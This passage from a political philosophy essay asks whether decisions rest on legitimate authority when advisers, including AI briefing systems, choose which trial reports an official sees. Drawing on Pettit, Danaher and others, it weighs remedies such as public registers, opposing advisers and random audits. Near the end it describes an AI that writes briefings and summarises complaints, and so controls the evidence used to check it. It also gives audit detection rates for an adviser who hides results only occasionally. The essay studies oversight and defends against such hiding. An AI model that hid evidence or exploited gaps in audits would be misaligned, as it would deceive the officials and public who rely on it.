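On a mixed view like Danaher's, the skilful adviser's accuracy is a good reason to listen to him, but not to let him hide reports. He could tell the agency head openly that he thinks the product works, or the legislature could give him her job. Hiding reports helps him only when she would otherwise have disagreed with him, which is also when it matters whom the law appointed to decide.

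### Power over what the decider can consider

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) defends the republican idea that people are unfree when they are subject to someone else's will, even a kind person's, which he calls domination. A woman who may vote only with her husband's permission is dominated in this sense. The power to mislead someone about an option can also be a form of domination, as can the power to block it.

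An adviser who could safely hide part of the file dominates the agency head. Being his boss doesn't fully protect her, because she can dismiss him only for something she finds out about. Rubel and colleagues observe a similar relationship in Russia, where oligarchs depend on staying in favour with the president, while he needs at least some cooperation from them.

According to Pettit, domination comes in degrees, depending partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. This suggests a remedy that doesn't rely on the adviser's character. If the laboratory put every report on a public register, the adviser would have less power over the agency head.

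Some philosophers deny that unused power makes anyone unfree. On a view that Moen associates with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them. On this view, an adviser who could hide reports but never does leaves the agency head as free as before. Even if the adviser does hide reports, the agency head can still refuse. However, Pettit explains that defenders of this view can say that misleading someone reduces her overall freedom, because she can no longer choose an option without being misled about it.

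This dispute matters less for the public than for the agency head, who has no personal right to approve products anyway. Pettit's argument about the state is more relevant. Since every law disappoints somebody, he proposes a "tough-luck test", under which people who lose out should be able to blame bad luck rather than a will hostile or indifferent to their interests. He thinks they can if everyone has an equal share of control over those in power. He recommends that officials with specialised jobs be appointed under conditions of transparency and accountability. He would also require officials to justify their actions by considerations that all sides accept as relevant.

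If the agency head approves a product with eight favourable trials on the full record and it then injures someone, that person has had tough luck. The injury is not just tough luck if the partisan adviser got the product through, because he could not have publicly justified the approval by saying that he wanted it. The careless adviser was indifferent too, but Pettit applies the test to political arrangements rather than individual acts. One careless briefing may be tough luck at an agency that trains its staff and checks their work, but not at one where nobody cares whether anyone opens the folder.

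*Friendly AI will still be our master* extends the republican argument to benevolent machines, claiming that a superintelligent AI would dominate people as long as it could interfere in their choices without reference to their interests. Morgan Luck replies in *Super-AI* that an agent could have such power without leaving people less free, provided it sought to give them as much freedom as possible while still being able to interfere for the right reasons. Both papers discuss machines far more powerful than a briefing system. But if Luck is right, an AI adviser committed to protecting the agency head's ability to decide might not dominate her, though she would still need some way of knowing that it had this commitment.

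### Democratic consent

Noggle (2021) explains in *Manipulation in Politics* that manipulation is a particular problem for democracies because their governments are supposed to get their authority from the consent of the governed. James Fishkin objects that manipulation distorts the public will, and Assef Sharon goes further, arguing that manipulated opinions "express no independent will". Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, likewise treat political legitimacy as a function of autonomy.

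In the agency case, voters influence approvals indirectly, by electing the legislators who set up the agency and decide what its head must consider. If the head decides on evidence that a partisan has secretly chosen, voters lose much of that influence, even though nobody manipulated them and every election was fair.

Fishkin's remedy is deliberation. Keith Dowding proposes conditions under which persuasion in a deliberative democracy is neither coercive nor manipulative. A persuader must offer the reasons that convinced him, and he must want to find the truth or reach an agreement together with his listener, which requires being willing to change his own mind. The partisan adviser meets neither condition. The sincere adviser may have been convinced by the three reports he sends, but he gives the agency head no chance to change the adviser's mind about the reports he leaves out.

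A defence lawyer may also fail to meet Dowding's conditions, but courts are not illegitimate because they listen to her. Noggle presents the conditions only as sufficient to rule out manipulation, so failing to meet them does not prove manipulation. Nathanial Klemp describes a middle ground between deliberation and manipulation called "strategic persuasion", which is less desirable than deliberation but has a legitimate place in politics. An adviser who argued openly for approval might be using strategic persuasion.

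Sharon doubts that deliberation solves the problem, because public discussion gives manipulators more opportunities. Deliberation also can't reveal facts that nobody present knows. A meeting about the product would help the agency head only if someone there had read the other seven reports.

William Riker defended the chairman of an aviation club who arranged a series of votes on which planes to lease so that his preference would win. Different voting procedures would have produced different results, so none was neutral, and Riker saw no reason for the chairman to act against his own preference. This defence depends on the club having no settled preference for the chairman to override. An adviser who says that no briefing is neutral either cannot rely on it, because the agency head would refuse if she saw the full record, and his selection overrides that preference. He would have a better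 case if the evidence were so complicated that her decision depended on the order in which she read it. Even then, the lack of a uniquely correct method would not make all methods equally legitimate, as Noggle says about drawing electoral districts.

### Decisions the public cannot follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. A human may still make the final decision. Danaher argues that procedures are legitimate only if people can understand them and take part in them, and that increasing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

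One of Danaher's examples is Amazon's warehouses, where software stores goods wherever there is space. The workers know this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could go the same way. He doesn't think it is enough for people to know what a system is for. If a system helps officials exercise coercive authority over people, those people need to be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every detail of how it works.

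This argument fits some AI advisers better than others. If a system followed a rule of sending three favourable reports, announcing the rule would remove the difficulty, because anybody could understand it. But if nobody could explain why the system chose those reports, there would be no rule to announce.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such obligations, so the paper questions whether the standards for human governments suit them. This reply doesn't help much at the agency, where a human official decides and owes the public an explanation. If she can't find out why the system chose those reports, her explanation will be incomplete.

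Danaher also doubts that human review is enough. Some systems are too complex for people to interpret. When experts can interpret a system, courts and citizens will have to depend on those experts, which replaces algocracy with epistocracy. He answers the objection that people already defer to experts by calling this a compromise we should probably overcome if we could, and he adds that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and citizens. However, he doesn't want to dismantle these systems, because they can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. Tal Zarsky argues that they may also be less biased than officials, although Danaher notes that programmers can build their own biases into them.

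### Adopting a selection rule in advance

Officials rely on staff to decide what they read. If this deprived their decisions of authority, hardly any government decision would carry authority. A decider who chooses how her staff select evidence can reasonably claim the resulting decisions as her own, even if she doesn't know exactly what they left out.

Pettit's theory gives this defence some support, because he thinks a hindrance does not reduce someone's freedom if it is subject to her own will. If a woman asks a colleague to keep her phone while she works and return it whenever she asks, he isn't dominating her. Dzoba writes in *Guarding Against Imperium* that Pettit has developed the idea of "counter control" partly to explain how interference is possible without domination.

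Suppose the agency head decides on two hundred products a year, each with ten trials, and asks her staff for one line per product stating how many trials were favourable. On the assumptions used earlier, she would make the same decisions as if she had read every report. She has authorised her staff to leave out nearly everything, but she still controls the decisions.

The decider has to know what a rule is before she can claim its results as her own. A technical description somewhere in the files may not be enough. Andrew Sabl, whose work Noggle discusses, warns that politicians can disguise their manoeuvres by overwhelming people with information about procedure. The people affected by her decisions should also be able to find out the rule. Otherwise, they won't know whether they were unlucky or subject to somebody else's will.

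The rule also has to serve the decider's purposes as an official. The overworked official who asked for only the reasons to approve chose that rule freely and could have changed it at any time. But the public gave her the power to approve products so that she would judge them, and her rule kept her from doing that.

Finally, she must be able to ask what evidence the rule leaves out and to revoke the rule. If she can't ask, she may never learn that the rule works badly, and learning this won't help her unless she can revoke it.

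| Selection rule | Does the decider know it? | Does it serve her official purposes? | Can she change it? | Can she ask what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of favourable trials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partisan adviser's hidden rule | No | No | Only if she discovers it | Yes, but he may lie |
| Announced rule, other reports withheld | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes, but he may refuse |
| "Only reasons to approve" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
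| Prosecutor's investigation | Yes | No | No | Yes, but some tests never took place |

The judge would have no reason to adopt the prosecutor's rule, because she is right 70% of the time with or without his evidence. She has no reason to reject an incriminating result when it arrives, but that doesn't give her a reason to choose the method that produced it. The agency head has little more reason to choose her adviser's method. The announced recommendations raise her confidence to just over 70%, so by her own standard, following them is barely better than refusing every product.

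The judge's verdicts would be much more accurate if she could impose her own standard on the prosecutor, whereas merely knowing his rule did not improve them. Suppose she could commit to convicting only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, and the prosecutor knew this. He would then maximize convictions by designing an investigation that incriminated all 30 guilty defendants but only about three innocent ones. She would be right about 97% of the time, even though he would want convictions as much as before.

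Her verdicts could have authority even though she didn't choose the prosecutor's methods, because her authority comes from the legal system. The people who design that system may have good reasons to let prosecutors run investigations, especially if defence lawyers can order their own tests. But if nobody opposed this prosecutor, the innocent people convicted on his evidence could reasonably object to the arrangement.

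### Standing by the decision afterwards

If the agency head later reads all ten reports and stands by her approval, she makes a second decision on the full record, which can give the approval authority from then on. If eight trials were favourable, she can approve again by her original standard. If only five were, she would have to lower that standard or find another reason, and she would owe the public an explanation of which she had done. In some theories of autonomy, it also matters whether a person endorses her choice on reflection, but her endorsement can't by itself show that other people should accept it.

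A second decision on the full record doesn't fix the defect in the first, because anyone who bought the product in the meantime relied on an approval the decider gave without that record. Her choice is also different the second time, because refusing now means withdrawing the product from sale and admitting that someone misled her, rather than just keeping it off the market. Pettit says that attaching a penalty to an option replaces it with a different one. So the adviser may have made refusal harder for her even after she has seen everything he hid.

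A colleague who took no part in the original approval could read the file and say whether he would have approved the product at the start. Somebody other than the adviser should assemble the file, or the colleague's decision could also rest on selected evidence.

### Advisers on opposite sides

If the agency head can't find a neutral adviser, she might use two who want opposite results, so that what she can consider no longer depends on one person's will. This resembles what Pettit calls contestatory control, in which courts, independent media and campaigning groups can challenge the government.

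Giving the two advisers equal space hides the difference between a weak record and a strong one. Suppose each adviser may send up to three reports, and the agency head takes them at face value. If between three and seven of the ten trials were favourable, she receives three reports of each kind and stays at 50%. If nine were favourable, she receives three good reports and the only bad one, which puts her at 69%, so she still refuses. She would approve only if all ten were favourable. To avoid this, the agency could let both advisers send everything they have, or give her the totals itself.

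Opposing advisers also can't be relied on to mention something that neither wants known. For example, a manufacturer and its competitor might both keep quiet about a risk their products share. One side may also have far more resources, as when a manufacturer employs fifty scientists and the patients who oppose it have none.

Danaher considers a technological version of the idea, in which everyone has an AI assistant to help them understand the algorithms that affect them. He objects that organisations with large datasets would benefit more than individuals, and that most people would have to rely on somebody else to design their assistant. They might also defer to it. He points out that in chess played by teams of humans and computers, being a top player can be a disadvantage, because top players second-guess the computer too much.

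The first two objections are less serious for an agency, which could afford its own system and experts to test it. But a second system can find the missing reports only if it has access to them. If both systems receive the same incomplete file, the agency head learns very little from their agreement.

### When the adviser vouches for himself

Advance authorisation is harder to defend when the adviser also supplies the evidence for trusting him. Suppose the agency head keeps her selection rule because the products she approved have done well. If the adviser who applies the rule also compiles the reports on those products, he can select that evidence too. The staff of Mele's King George controlled both what he knew when he made a law and what he later heard about its effects. George could have adopted a sensible rule for his briefings, kept the power to change it, and asked every week what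 his staff had left out, and still learned nothing they wanted to hide. An AI system that writes an agency's briefings and summarises complaints about approved products could have the same power.

People always rely on some sources to assess others, and nobody can check everything from the beginning. A defender of advance authorisation might therefore reply that this objection would rule out trusting anyone. But the objection applies only when the person being trusted controls whether others can expose him. An adviser's good record is evidence of his honesty only if news of a bad record would have reached the agency head.

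She can get better evidence by checking files he doesn't control. Suppose the laboratory sends her the complete record for one past product, chosen at random. If the adviser always hides unfavourable results, she is almost certain to catch him, because more than 99% of ten-trial records contain at least one. But if he hides results in only one file in twenty, checking ten files gives her a 40% chance of finding an example, and she would have to check 59 to reach 95%. An adviser who stayed honest until a product he cared about came up would pass every check before then.

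She could ask an auditor to vouch for him, but then someone would have to vouch for the auditor. Pettit discusses the same problem for states, since a government strong enough to protect citizens from one another is also strong enough to dominate them. The traditional republican answer is a mixed constitution, in which no single person or body rules. Likewise, the agency head doesn't need a perfectly reliable source if she has several that the adviser doesn't control. The laboratory could publish a list of its trials, hospitals could report injuries directly to her, and the auditor could choose files without telling the adviser. Each might make mistakes, but the adviser would have to deceive or corrupt all three to be sure of keeping the bad results from her.
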